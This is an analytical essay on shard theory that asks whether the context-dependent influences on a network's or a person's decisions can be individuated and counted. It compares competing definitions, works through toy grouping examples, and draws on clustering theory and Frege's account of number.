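# Counting shards: can the contextual influences on a network's decisions be told apart and numbered?

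## What is a shard, and why would anyone count them?

Shard theory is a research programme about how people and artificial neural networks come to have values. According to the theory, a learner ends up with many influences on its decisions, called shards, each active only in some circumstances. This differs from an older picture in which the learner has one master goal or one fixed scale of preference. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out the idea in September 2022 in an essay, *The shard theory of human values*. Both work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue. The practical hope behind the theory is that if researchers knew which rewards produce which values, they could choose rewards that produce the values they want.

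People who use shard theory routinely talk about "shards" in the plural, but it isn't clear whether anyone can tell one shard from another and count them.

### Networks, circuits and reward

An artificial neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters. The input is a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel in an image. The first layer multiplies that list by its own parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as turning negative results into zero, and passes a new list to the next layer, which does much the same. In a network that makes decisions, the final list gives a probability for each thing it could do next. GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, has 44 layers (of a more elaborate kind) and 20,554,567,680 parameters, according to the description the group published with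 it. The model's core function is to predict the next fragment of a text.

Training sets those parameters by starting with random values and adjusting them slightly, over a great many examples, in whichever direction improves the output. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) uses the word "grown" for this, in contrast to ordinary programming. As a result, a finished network consists of billions of unlabelled numbers, without the named functions a programmer can read in an ordinary program. Anyone studying the network has to work out which numbers act together. A part that carries out an identifiable computation, such as detecting a red disc in the middle of an image, is called a circuit.

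Reinforcement learning is one way to train such a system. The learner acts and receives a number, called the reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make whatever led to high reward more likely to happen again. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues against the common inference that the trained system will seek reward. On Turner's view, reward acts on the learner by changing it. For example, a reward for picking up trash strengthens the subroutines that recognised the trash, moved towards it and put it away. Each occasion on which this happens is a reinforcement event, and credit assignment is the step that determines which computations get strengthened.

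Shard theory treats the brain as a learner of the same general kind. In Udell's *Shard Theory*, an overview from August 2022, the neocortex corresponds to the network. It is more or less random at birth, and older structures beneath it supply the reward. Some people dispute how blank the newborn cortex is, but the counting problem doesn't depend on that. Udell guesses that the brain might assign credit by strengthening every computation that ran in the last thirty seconds and wasn't running just before. Such a crude algorithm would strengthen many computations at once, including those behind random twitches. The twitches fade later because they don't reliably come before a reward. But a single reward has already strengthened many computations, and it isn't obvious whether to count the result as one thing or several.

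In shard theory, a circuit's "context" is the set of inputs it receives from the rest of the network or brain. The outside world affects the circuit only through those inputs. If two toddlers are in the same kitchen but only one saw the juice go into the cupboard, a circuit that responds to "juice is in the cupboard" receives that input only in the toddler who saw it. The inputs needn't be about the outside world. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Pope gave the example of a shard that activates when a person notices their own thoughts turning rude, and that steers the next thoughts elsewhere.

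### The baby and the juice

Pope and Turner's founding example concerns a baby who comes to like juice.

At first the baby has no concept of juice, but it has an inborn circuit that produces reward when sugar reaches the tongue. One day the baby's arm happens to close on a juice pouch, and some juice ends up in its mouth. The reward circuit fires, and credit assignment strengthens the computations that were active just beforehand, including whatever linked a certain shape in the middle of the visual field to a certain movement of the arm. After enough repetitions, the baby has a reflex to grab juice when it is in front of them. This reflex is simple and involves no planning. In Udell's version of the story, which uses a lollipop, a bright red disc in central vision triggers a reach.

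Meanwhile the baby's brain is learning to predict what it will see and hear next, and in doing so it develops a rough model of the room, in which objects stay put when they go out of view. Suppose the juice is behind the baby, the model represents it there, and the baby happens to turn round. The pouch comes into view, the old reflex fires, and sugar reaches the tongue again. This time credit assignment strengthens the turning as well as the grabbing. No juice was visible when the baby began to turn, so the trigger for turning is of a new kind: the presence of juice behind the baby in its model of the room.

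Over months of repetition, these behaviors chain together. Turning leads to grabbing, crawling leads to turning, and crying brings a parent who brings the pouch. Eventually the baby can consider a plan before acting, and the computations it has built up affect which plan it chooses. Plans that end in juice, according to the baby's model of the world, become more probable, and plans without juice perhaps become less so. Pope and Turner call this "bidding" for plans, a metaphor that refers only to these changes in probability, and they call the whole collection of computations the juice-shard.

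Roughly, a shard is a set of computations that influences decisions in some contexts and that grew out of similar past rewards. A component such as "if juice is in front of me, grab it" is a subshard. The exact wording of the definitions matters a good deal, but this loose version is enough to show how the theory extends to other values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where Turner held a postdoc, gives friendship as an example. A friend's smile triggers reward, credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led up to it (deciding to meet, telling a joke), and the person acquires a "friendship-shard" that favours the friend's company when the friend is nearby.

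Someone with a juice-shard and a friendship-shard seems to have two shards mostly because the two have names, and the names come from what an observer thinks the computations are about. The story gives no way to tell whether the habit of telling jokes and the habit of arranging to meet are parts of one shard or two shards that developed together.

### What depends on the number

One could shrug at this. Plenty of useful nouns have fuzzy edges. But some of shard theory's best explanations need separate parties.

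Pope uses shards to explain why someone might put Oreos where they can't see them. Pope told Filan that a person with one fixed value for Oreos and one for fitness would have no reason to hide the packet, because they could weigh the two and eat or not eat. In Pope's explanation, thinking about one's health and looking at an Oreo are different contexts that activate different shards, and the shards active in the first context favour plans that prevent the second. Udell gives the example of someone who turns down a place at a top law school for fear that life there would feed an egotistical streak they dislike. In Udell's account, the person's other shards jointly steer away from a future full of rewards that would strengthen the egotistical one.

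Both accounts need at least two influences with different triggers and different strengths, but the behaviour alone doesn't establish that these exist. Any set of context-dependent influences can also be written as a single rule that takes the whole context as its input: with an Oreo in view, do this; with health in mind and no Oreo in view, do that. The single rule predicts the same hiding of packets. "Multiple shards" therefore means more than "behaviour that varies with context" only if it is a claim about how the internal machinery is divided.

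More recent work on AI has the same need under other names. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes how training gives some "cognitive patterns" more influence and others less. These patterns are computations inside an AI that affect its actions. A pattern's influence is the degree to which the AI's actions depend on it, judged by how much it shifts the probabilities of actions and in how many contexts. This measure is sensible, but using it requires knowing where a pattern stops. Suppose a robot picks up visible trash with probability 0.9, and either of two circuits inside it is sufficient for that. Disabling one circuit changes nothing, but disabling both lowers the probability to 0.1. With the same robot and the same measurements, someone who counts the circuits as two patterns will find that each, taken alone, makes no difference,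 while someone who counts them as one pattern will find that it makes a difference of 0.8.

When Mallen and Shlegeris ascribe a "motivation" to an AI, they mean a model of its inputs and outputs, and they explicitly don't claim that the AI contains a mechanism with the same structure. Their predictions about behaviour can hold without such a mechanism, but anyone who wants to find the circuit and weaken it needs the mechanism to exist.

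*From personas to intentions*, a research agenda from 2026, goes further and calls for an account of which of a model's drives override which. With such an account, one could tell, for example, whether avoiding harm overrides helpfulness, and predict at what point. Ranking the drives requires identifying them first, and the agenda concedes that the basic units of such a theory are not yet known. They might be a small number of dimensions along which training moves a model, or the important division might be between what is active only in some contexts and what is active in all. Counting whole models raises a similar problem. In *Counting (on) large language models*, Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) argue that much of the writing on these systems assumes an answer to what makes something one language model but lacks any framework for counting them.

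### Exactly forty-six

*Definitive confirmation of shard theory* was Turner's April Fools' post of 2023. In it, Turner claims to have downloaded gpt-neox-20b, EleutherAI's twenty-billion-parameter model, after a year of theorising and long comment threads, and to have noticed that it had shards, "exactly forty-six" of them. Turner professes embarrassment at having argued for months about something that one download could settle. One reader replied to the count by saying that human DNA has forty-six shards too. The post also has GPT-4 name some of the shards, including a Procrastination Shard, which makes the model urge users to read one more forum post before doing anything in the real world.

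The pun is on the way large models are saved. Because a large model makes an unwieldy file, software can split it into pieces, which engineers call shards. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, offers GPT-NeoX-20B for download in forty-six shards. The second, *gpt-neox-20b / model-00002-of-00046.safetensors*, is 910 megabytes. The number of shards depends on the maximum size set by the person saving the model, not on what the model learned. An older Hugging Face guide, *Instantiate a big model*, gives a default maximum of 5 gigabytes. According to the current guide, *Loading models*, the software leaves anything up to 50 gigabytes whole. GPT-NeoX-20B is about 41 gigabytes, so it would have about nine shards at the older setting and one at the current setting.

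The joke works because nobody could have corrected the figure, as no procedure for counting shards existed. Turner's own group had recently reported what the post calls subcircuits of a "cheese-shard" in a maze-solving network. That was a serious finding about parts of a shard, but it did not include a count of shards.

File shards also show that an exact count can be uninformative. An index assigns every block of parameters to its file, but the number of files depends on how someone chose to split the model for storage. A count of shards in Pope and Turner's sense would have to stay stable when the researcher changes a similarly arbitrary setting.

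That June, Pope told Filan that shards can both suggest plans and judge them, and Filan asked whether any given shard does both. Pope answered that some shards might specialise in one job, that there might be different versions of the same underlying shard, or that the two jobs might divide the shards cleanly. Pope declined to choose because no evidence favoured one framework over another. That was reasonable, but it means that nine months after co-writing the founding essay, Pope had no rule for saying when two roles make two shards.

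### Three questions about number

"How many shards are there?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

The least demanding question is whether a network has more than one shard. Answering it doesn't require knowing how many there are, or how strong an influence must be to count as one. It might be enough to show that two influences on the network's decisions can change independently, so that weakening one leaves the other unchanged.

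Counting shards exactly requires a rule for when to stop dividing them and when to stop merging them, and the rule has to give the same count no matter who applies it.

*Which computations belong to which shard?* Knowing the number of shards doesn't answer this. Three of the baby's computations are grabbing juice that is in view, turning round when the juice is behind it, and reaching for a lollipop. There are five ways to sort these into groups that don't overlap, and three of the five have exactly two groups. Two researchers could therefore agree that the baby has two shards here but disagree about what is in them. One might group the two juice computations, while the other might group grabbing and reaching because both respond to something in view.

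A complete list of which computations belong together would also settle the number of shards, since we could count the groups. But computations may be related by degrees. Suppose a good measure of relatedness gave 0.9 for grabbing and turning round, 0.6 for grabbing and reaching for the lollipop, and 0.5 for turning round and reaching for the lollipop. If we group computations that score above 0.4, the baby has one shard. With a cut-off of 0.7 it has two, and with 0.95 it has three.

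## What makes two computations parts of the same shard?

People can argue usefully about a cut-off for relatedness only once they know what is being measured. Pope and Turner's founding essay offers something to measure by defining a shard as "contextually activated computations" that are downstream of "similar historical reinforcement events". The first phrase describes each computation alone, as running in some circumstances and not in others. The second describes a relation between computations, so it is the only part of the definition that can be used to group them.

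Pope and Turner treat the baby's habits of grabbing juice and turning around for it as parts of one shard because similar rewards strengthened both. The habits have different triggers, so grouping computations by trigger would put them in separate shards.

### What the short form leaves out

Most people who write about shard theory use a shorter definition. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, summarized the theory in nine theses in December 2022, and the first describes shards as "contextually activated decision influences". *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a question posted to a discussion forum in 2026, still starts from Chan's list. Udell and Noosphere89 define shards as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations" in the wiki entry on shard theory at the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers. The summary from CHAI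 includes some of the history by describing shards as "formed by reinforcement events", but it omits the word "similar". Chan's fuller definition, which comes later in the same text as his theses, also omits it.

These abbreviations change the count. "If juice is in front of me, grab it" is a contextually activated decision influence, so under the short form it is a shard by itself. So are turning round and crying for a parent. The baby then has as many shards as it has habits of this kind, and "juice-shard" is at best a label for several of them. Adding "formed by reinforcement events" doesn't reduce the count, because reinforcement formed all the baby's learned habits. Only the word "similar" provides a basis for grouping two computations into the same shard.

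Turner's own usage isn't always stricter. In an early comment, Turner described "values" and "subshards" together, as computations that past reinforcement shaped and that often steer towards whatever reinforced them. The example was a reluctance to take COVID tests. Turner had once tested positive and realised that this meant isolating alone, which weakened the decision to test. Turner called the outcome an anti-COVID-test subshard. By the founding definition, it belongs in a larger shard with whatever else grew out of similar disappointments, which might involve other medical tests or other things that leave a person alone. Turner didn't name the larger shard and didn't need to, since the subshard explains the reluctance by itself.

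The founding essay describes shards as just collections of subshards. Someone who uses the short form of the definition therefore counts subshards instead of the collections that the full definition calls shards.

### Context, history and target

There are three obvious ways to group computations into shards. The context criterion groups computations activated by the same or similar contexts. The history criterion groups computations produced by similar reinforcement events. The target criterion groups computations that steer towards the same outcome.

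Suppose an office worker has picked up three habits: taking a donut on seeing one, going into a certain bakery to buy one when walking past, and saying yes when a colleague offers one. Sugar strengthened the first two habits, and colleagues' smiles strengthened the third. The context criterion gives three shards because each habit has a different trigger. The history criterion gives two, one strengthened by sugar and one by smiles. The target criterion gives one because all three habits end with the worker eating a donut.

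None of these counts is a mistake, and each could be useful. If the worker could no longer taste sugar, the taking and the buying would probably both fade for lack of reward, while the polite yes would continue. Someone who wanted to predict that would sort by history, while a dentist might prefer to sort by target.

The founding example of the baby can't show whether history or target makes computations parts of the same shard, because everything that sugar strengthened there also tends to lead to juice. Turner supplied a better test in a reply to Jacy Reese Anthis's *Unpacking "Shard Theory" as Hunch, Question, Theory, and Insight* (2022). In his example, an agent is trained on mazes where it starts on the left and the exit is always red and somewhere in the right half. Turner suggests that the agent may end up with one component that favours moving right and another that favours moving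 towards red things. Such an agent would go right in a new maze with nothing red in it, but would head for a red square if one were in view.

The two components are one shard by the history criterion, because they share the same history: every reward the agent received came from reaching a red exit on the right. They are two shards by the target criterion, and the difference between them shows once someone puts a red square on the left. Turner calls them "sub-components" of the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), so the example doesn't contradict the founding definition. But the example is interesting only because the two components can favor different actions, which the founding definition makes a conflict within a single shard.

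In a footnote to *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* (2022), Thomas Kwa describes a contrasting case, a concern for animal suffering that seems to have had at least three origins. The concern had high status in Kwa's culture, and Kwa had done some abstract thinking that linked animal suffering to human suffering, which Kwa already cared about. After a month as a vegan, Kwa also decided that the version of themselves without associations between animals and food had the better moral intuitions. Sorting shards by target would make this concern one shard, while sorting them by history would make it several that happen to recommend the same things. Kwa offers the case as a reason to doubt that an "animal suffering bad" shard simply outcompeted some "animal suffering okay" shards.

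### Why Pope and Turner don't sort by goal

Pope and Turner reject the target criterion in an appendix to the founding essay, although names like "juice-shard" and "friendship-shard" suggest it. They write that the subshards of one shard mostly don't steer towards the same kind of future. They also point out that the same urge, such as the urge to eat a donut, may come from a donut-shard, a hedonic shard (roughly, one that grew out of pleasant experiences in general) or a social shard. So sharing a goal is neither necessary nor sufficient for two computations to belong to the same shard.

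This makes sense given how simple most subshards are supposed to be. Pope and Turner estimate that most shards are "optimizers" only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is one. A reflex that closes the hand on a certain shape doesn't represent a future with juice in it. An observer could say that the reflex is "for" juice, but could equally well say that it is for sugar or for holding pouches, because these always came together in the baby's experience, as red and right did in the exit example. The target of such a simple computation is partly the observer's choice, so a count of shards based on their targets also depends on that choice.

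The same goes for broader values. Turner has remarked that "family shard" is an abstraction over heterogeneous subshards. One might prompt someone to phone a parent on Sundays, another to bristle when an outsider criticises a sibling, and a third to linger in a kitchen that smells like the one at home. These would have different triggers and would steer towards, respectively, a conversation, the end of an argument and staying in the kitchen.

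But the history criterion may not group them either. The reward from a parent's voice and the reward from silencing a critic are only loosely similar. Turner chose the word "shard" partly with crystals in mind, because a crystal looks different from one face to the next. One can check that a crystal's faces belong to a single solid body, but the founding definition connects the parts of a family shard only through a shared history, and these parts may not share much of one. Like "the weather", "family shard" could be a perfectly good expression without picking out anything that one could count.

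We also can't get a list of shards by asking. In the founding essay, Pope and Turner admit that there is no clean way to query all shards. If shards depend on context, the question "what do you value?" is itself a context, and it will activate some shards and not others. It would probably miss the donut-shard, since, as they note, most people wouldn't list donuts among their values.

Other writers still connect shards with targets. Udell's *Shard Theory* defines shards in terms of circuits but later connects them with utility functions. A utility function ranks all possible worlds by how much an agent prefers them, often by giving each world a score. Udell argues that a complete utility function is far too big for a brain, so a person carries a rough version, split into "a few shards, each representing a term". A term here is something the person wants, which makes it a target.

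Even if one accepts that picture, the ranking doesn't fix the number of terms. Suppose someone's score for a day is 2 points for each hour with friends plus 1 point for each glass of juice. One could write this as two terms, one for friends and one for juice. One could also write it as a term that gives 1 point per hour and 1 per glass, plus another that gives 1 more point per hour, or split the friends term in half and write three terms. The total is the same for every possible day, so the person's preferences fit each version equally well.

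Chan had a stronger reason for caring about targets. In the discussion under the nine theses, Chan took shard theory's distinctive claim to be that different shards care about different things, with one caring about juice, another about ice cream and another about candy. The existence of fragments doesn't distinguish the theory from its rivals, since, as Chan observed, one can almost always chop an agent's behaviour into fragments, even if the agent is perfectly rational and has a single goal.

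This is awkward for shard theory. Pope and Turner say that shards aren't groups of computations with a common goal. If they were, "this agent has many shards" would be informative, because it would rule out an agent with one goal. If shards are instead groups of computations with a common history, the claim may mean little more than that the agent was rewarded in more than one kind of situation. That is true of nearly every learner in a varied environment, whatever its goals.

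### Other definitions

Udell, Kwa, Chan and Leon Lang restated the definition within a few months of each other, and each changed what makes computations part of the same shard. Udell's overview came out just before the founding essay, and the other three wrote after it. Lang's *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (2023) goes through the theory claim by claim.

| Definition by | What a shard contains | What holds it together | Does a count follow? |
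|---|---|---|---|
| Pope and Turner | Computations that run in some contexts | Similar past reinforcement events | Only with a rule for "similar" |
| Udell | Subshards, each a simple circuit with a trigger | Chaining, where one subshard leads to the next | Only if chains never fork or join |
| Kwa | A single circuit | Responsibility for some behaviours | Only with a rule for where a circuit ends |
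| Chan | An influence on decisions that runs in some contexts | Nothing further | One per influence, if someone can separate the influences |
| Lang | Computations that were useful for reaching reward | The same or a similar type of reinforcement event | Only with a list of types |

Udell calls a typical shard a "chained" aggregation of many subshards. This is appealing because chaining is causal, so one could look for it in a working network without knowing anything about the network's past. But chains fork. A baby's crying brings a parent, who may bring a juice pouch or a hug. If everything on a chain belongs to one shard, then crying joins juice and hugs into a single shard, and a few more habits as versatile as crying would join most of what the baby does. If the shard stops at the fork, crying belongs to both the juice shard and the hug shard, or to neither.

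Separating shards by their physical parts instead is harder if they share some of those parts. Udell allows for isolated shards, but also for shards that connect to each other and share feature detectors, the parts of a network that recognise things like a red disc. Turner has guessed that even the most advanced shards don't have private models of the world that they can use separately from the rest. If that's right, shards overlap physically, and anyone who counts them has to decide how to treat the shared parts.

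Lang compares shards to trees in a forest. The trunk of each tree is an action that leads immediately to reward. The branches are actions that bring the learner to a situation nearer the trunk, and twigs grow on the branches as the learner discovers ways to reach those situations in turn. All the computations on one tree form one shard, so the natural way to count shards is to count trunks. But opening the fridge leads to juice on some days and to cheese on others. A branch grows from only one trunk, so the picture works only if one counts the habit of opening the fridge twice or lets trees grow into each other.

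It is also unclear what makes two trunks different. Lang groups computations that steered towards the same or a similar *type* of reinforcement event, so the grouping depends on what counts as a type, much as the founding definition depended on what counts as "similar". Drinking apple juice and drinking grape juice could be one type or two. Jacob Drori, in *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, ran into this problem when trying to turn the definition into code, and had to choose a stand-in for "similar".

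These definitions can disagree about a single, simple computation. Suppose the baby scratches its ear just before the juice arrives, and credit assignment also strengthens the scratching. Under Pope and Turner's wording, the scratching is part of the juice-shard because it is downstream of the same kind of reward as the grabbing. Under Lang's wording, it is in no shard because it was never useful. Lang notices this and finds it uncomfortable, because it means that a trained agent contains two sorts of learned computation and that shards make up only one of them. For Udell, such jitters can survive as "rote tics", which never gather a body of subshards around them. Under Kwa's wording, the scratching is a small shard of its own, since some circuit is responsible for it.

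We know what triggers the scratching, what strengthened it and what it does, but we still can't say which shard it is in without first choosing whose definition of a shard to use. The scratching would probably fade, so perhaps it isn't worth worrying about in itself, but it is about the easiest case we could ask for.

### Chan's and Lang's objections

In December 2022, Chan complained that shard theory had no very precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding an agent's shards from a description of the agent. Chan also admitted to being confused about how to identify a shard in a neural network, or even in Chan's own mind, and proposed building a formal model, even a toy one, and trying to find shards in small game-playing networks. An early commenter on the founding essay had also wanted more precision. The commenter took a shard to be a group of neurons and asked exactly how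 many neurons were in one, whether the number changed over time, and whether neurons moved from one shard to another.

Lacking a procedure for counting something is less serious than lacking a definition of it. Nobody can count the grains of sand on a beach, but the number still means something, because it's clear enough what a grain is and where the beach stops. Shard theory lacked both a procedure and a definition, so even with better tools for inspecting neural networks, Chan could not have determined whether the ear-scratching circuit was part of the juice-shard.

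Lang objects that the definition names certain computations but predicts nothing about them: "Definitions do not constitute theorems." Lang considers one possible reply, that the definition predicts whatever came before a reward will be more likely next time. Lang agrees that this is true but finds it close to a tautology, at least for an artificial learner whose training algorithm works by making such things more likely. The prediction is less empty for people, because nobody knows for certain that the brain learns this way.

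A definition doesn't have to predict anything, but it is more useful if the things it groups together have other properties in common. "Mammal" groups animals that feed their young on milk, and these animals also share many other traits, such as hair and three small bones in the middle ear. "Animal that weighs more than a kilogram" is just as clear but much less useful. The history criterion is worth having if computations with similar pasts also have something else in common. They might strengthen and weaken together, for example, or tend to be active together. Lang's objection has force because nobody had shown this for shards.

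Anthis went further and suggested that one could replace "shard" with "value" throughout the founding essay and lose very little. On this view, Pope and Turner were building a language in which someone might later state a theory. In a sympathetic comparison, Anthis likened this language to the causal diagrams that let statisticians state claims about cause and effect clearly.

Turner replied that Pope and Turner had chosen the word "shard" with care, but that calling the present version "shard theory" may have been a mistake because the work did not yet make precise predictions. Turner thought it did make informal ones, such as in the example of the maze with the red exit. Elsewhere, Turner had given the example of experiments in which people give in to cruel orders when an authoritative man in a lab coat is in charge. Showing them a chihuahua does not produce the same result. Turner's explanation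 was that past situations with authority figures had strengthened deference in similar situations, while past situations with small dogs had not.

That is a real prediction, so it answers the charge that the theory is empty, but it doesn't answer Chan's complaint. Turner attributes the obedience to two sorts of shard, one for deference and one for maintaining social relations, but the prediction would be the same if these were a single shard, or five. The prediction depends only on what strengthened the tendencies and which situations now trigger them.

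Turner was slow to produce a fuller theory, and later wrote of getting stuck and burning out before getting past the introductory material. Turner also wrote of turning to experiments, partly because nobody had yet confirmed the basic suspicion that real systems develop several situational shards.

Pope had described shards differently while the theory was still in draft. He suggested that one can call a three-layer network a single agent, call it three agents that pass messages to each other, or draw the boundaries in any other way that covers all the parameters without overlap, and training will proceed identically. He therefore expected a trained system to contain a continuous distribution of possible internal agents with somewhat different values, rather than a finite list of separate modules. He described shards as the regions where this distribution was dense.

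A dense region has a center but no definite edge, and two regions can be so close together that whether they count as one or two depends on the scale at which one looks. The founding essay then defined a shard as a set of computations, which gives it a definite edge, because each computation is either in the set or not.

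## Do activating contexts fix a number of shards?

The original definition of a shard groups computations by their history, but what triggers them is easier to observe. A researcher can feed inputs to a trained network and record which computations respond, whereas nobody has a complete record of what has rewarded an adult human. Sorting computations by trigger, as the context criterion does, would therefore be a more convenient way to count shards if it worked.

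According to the wiki entry *Shard Theory*, a shard that has led to reward becomes more likely to trigger when it next receives "similar cognitive inputs". Activation and similarity both come in degrees, so getting a whole number of shards requires choosing a threshold for each.

Suppose a child has one circuit that promotes grabbing juice and another that promotes grabbing milk. On a scale from 0 to 1, the juice circuit's activity is 0.9 when the child sees a juice carton, 0.6 for a milk carton and 0.3 for a photograph of a carton. The milk circuit's activity in the same three contexts is 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2. If a circuit counts as active at 0.7 or above, the two circuits have no activating contexts in common. With a cut-off of 0.5, the juice circuit is active for both cartons and the milk circuit only for milk, so they share one context out of two. With a cut-off of 0.35, both circuits are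 active for both cartons and neither is active for the photograph, so their activating contexts are identical. The same measurements could therefore support a count of two shards or one, depending on the cut-off.

Comparing the activities directly avoids this cut-off. Adding up the smaller of the two activities in each context gives 1.2, and adding up the larger gives 2.1. The similarity is the first sum divided by the second, which is 0.57. But someone still has to decide whether 0.57 means one shard or two.

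### Five habits in a row

Even an agreed cut-off for similarity may not fix the number. Take eight contexts that differ in how far away the baby believes the juice to be, from within reach (context 1) to the next room (context 8). The baby has five relevant computations, each of which is simply on or off:

- A promotes grabbing and is on in contexts 1 to 4.
- B promotes leaning forward and is on in contexts 2 to 5.
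- C promotes crawling and is on in contexts 3 to 6.
- D promotes pointing and is on in contexts 4 to 7.
- E promotes crying and is on in contexts 5 to 8.

The overlap of two computations can be defined as the number of contexts that activate both, divided by the number that activate at least one. Neighbours such as A and B share three of five contexts, an overlap of 0.6. Computations two places apart share two of six (0.33), and those three places apart share one of seven (0.14). A and E share none.

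One grouping rule joins chains of similar computations. If A is similar enough to B, and B to C, all three go in one shard. At a similarity cut-off of 0.5, this rule puts all five computations in a single shard, even though grabbing and crying never occur in the same context. At 0.7, no two computations are similar enough to join, so there are five shards.

A stricter rule requires every pair within a shard to reach the cut-off. At 0.5, no shard can hold more than two computations, so five computations need at least three shards. They can be grouped into three shards in three ways, leaving A, C or E by itself. At 0.3, two shards are enough, but crawling can be grouped either with grabbing and leaning or with pointing and crying.

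One could also keep the strict rule but let a computation belong to several shards, and count every group that can't be enlarged without breaking the rule. At 0.5 the shards are then AB, BC, CD and DE.

| Cut-off | Joining chains | Every pair must match, no shared members (fewest possible) | Every pair must match, shared members allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3, in three ways | 4 |
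| 0.3 | 1 | 2, in two ways | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2, in eight ways | 2 |

So two researchers could agree on the computations, the contexts, the measure of overlap and the cut-off, and still disagree about whether the baby has one shard or four.

### Why "similar" can't stand in for "same"

The reason is logical, so better measurements wouldn't remove it. If each computation belongs to exactly one shard, then being in the same shard is transitive: if A shares a shard with B, and B shares a shard with C, then A shares a shard with C. But similarity isn't transitive. A and B overlap by 0.6, and so do B and C, but A and C overlap by only 0.33.

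This is a familiar problem in philosophy. In *Closer*, De Clercq and Horsten (2005) discuss criteria of identity, which state when two descriptions or samples pick out the same thing. For shards, such a criterion might be "the shard of x is the shard of y if and only if x and y overlap by at least 0.5". Identity is transitive, so the relation on the right-hand side must be transitive too, or the criterion contradicts itself. Plausible candidates often fail this test. For example, in a long row of colour samples, each may look just like its neighbours while the ends plainly differ, so two samples can't be counted as having the same perceived colour just because nobody can tell them apart.

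De Clercq and Horsten build on the work of the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who considered two ways to make a non-transitive relation transitive. The first extends the relation, adding as little as possible. This always has a unique result, and for the baby it amounts to joining chains. The second cuts the relation back, removing as little as possible. This amounts to requiring every pair in a group to match, and it usually has several results. Williamson suggested preferring those with the fewest groups, but that still leaves three ways to sort the baby's habits at a cut-off of 0.5.

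De Clercq and Horsten propose allowing both additions and removals, and choosing the grouping that changes the fewest of the original judgments. In their example of five objects and six pairs judged to match, it takes four changes if we only add matches, three if we only remove them, and two if we do both. This approach is attractive because we can count changes instead of having to choose a rule.

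For the baby, the method produces a five-way tie between three groupings with three shards and two with two. At 0.5, the original judgments match four pairs: AB, BC, CD and DE. Putting everything in one shard adds six pairs, which counts as six changes. Each of the tied three-shard groupings drops two pairs, which counts as two changes. Grouping ABC together and DE together also takes two changes, because it adds AC and drops CD, and so does the mirror image, AB and CDE. No grouping takes fewer.

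Letting shards share members also avoids the contradiction, because x can then belong to more than one shard, and being in the same shard need not be transitive. This fits Udell's view that shards can share parts of the network. But the resulting count is also odd. At 0.5, the five habits make four shards, and removing the shard BC also removes half of AB and half of CD.

### When the groups are obvious

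Not every count by context is arbitrary. Suppose there are five other computations, F, G, H, J and K, and nineteen contexts. F is on in contexts 1 to 9, G in 1 to 10, H in 2 to 10, J in 10 to 18 and K in 11 to 19. The overlaps among F, G and H are 0.8 or 0.9, and J and K overlap by 0.8. The highest overlap between the two groups is 0.06, because H and J share only context 10.

Any cut-off from 0.1 to 0.8 gives the same two shards here, whether one joins chains or requires every pair to match. Similarity is transitive at all these cut-offs, so De Clercq and Horsten's method finds a grouping that needs no changes. The result changes only near the ends of the scale.

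The mathematics of clustering, the sorting of data into groups by similarity, supports the same distinction. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, start from a theorem that Jon Kleinberg published in 2002. Kleinberg considered methods that take the distances between items and return a single division into groups. He laid down three conditions:

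- Multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the groups unchanged.
- Every possible grouping results from some set of distances.
- If items in the same group move closer together and items in different groups move further apart, the groups stay as they were.

Each condition looks reasonable, but Kleinberg proved that no method satisfies all three.

Kuroda and colleagues explain that the problem comes from the condition about moving items. Suppose the baby's juice habits form one group. Later, the triggers for the kitchen habits become nearly identical to one another, as do those for the car habits, while the kitchen and car habits stay as far apart as before. No two habits in the group have moved farther apart, so the method must still return one group, even though it now contains two tight clusters.

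Kuroda and colleagues show that the conflict disappears if the method may return groups within groups. This should appeal to shard theorists, who already speak of shards and subshards. But a hierarchy doesn't have a single number of groups. The juice habits would form one group at one level and two at the next, so the number of shards would depend on which level we call "shards".

Infinitely many hierarchical methods also satisfy the adapted conditions, and some of them produce groupings that cannot be reconciled. But they all identify groups that are sufficiently well separated, so any finite list of these methods will agree on some groups if the gaps are wide enough. The width needed depends on the list, and no fixed width is enough for every possible method.

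If distance is one minus overlap, F, G and H are at most 0.2 from each other and at least 0.94 from J and K. By contrast, any two of the baby's five habits are at least 0.4 apart, and any group of two, three or four of them has a member only 0.4 from some habit outside the group. So no such group passes even the mildest test of separation, which is that its members all be closer to each other than any of them is to a habit outside the group.

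### Cards, crowns and clouds

Gottlob Frege argued in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884) that a statement of number is about a concept, such as "card" or "suit", which explains why the several counts of the baby's shards don't contradict each other. If you hand someone a stone and ask for its weight, they know what to find out, but if you hand them a pile of playing cards and ask for its number, they have to ask what to count. *Early Arguments from Grundlagen* (2025), a set of course notes on the book, lists the counts for an ordinary deck as one deck, four suits, 52 cards and 208 corners.

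"Group joined by chains at 0.5" and "group in which every pair reaches 0.5" are different concepts, so there's no contradiction in counting one of the first and three of the second. Choosing which concept to count under doesn't make the counts subjective. Frege made this point with the North Sea. We choose which stretch of water to call by that name, but the sea is still real, and we can be right or wrong about its size.

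But Frege also held that not every concept has a finite number attached to it. The concept has to mark off what falls under it "in a definite manner" and mustn't allow arbitrary division into parts. "Card" meets this condition because half a card isn't a card, but "red" doesn't, because any part of a red surface is also red. "Set of computations active in similar contexts" is more like "red". Removing crawling from a set that contained grabbing, leaning and crawling leaves another set of computations active in similar contexts, and those contexts are more similar than before.

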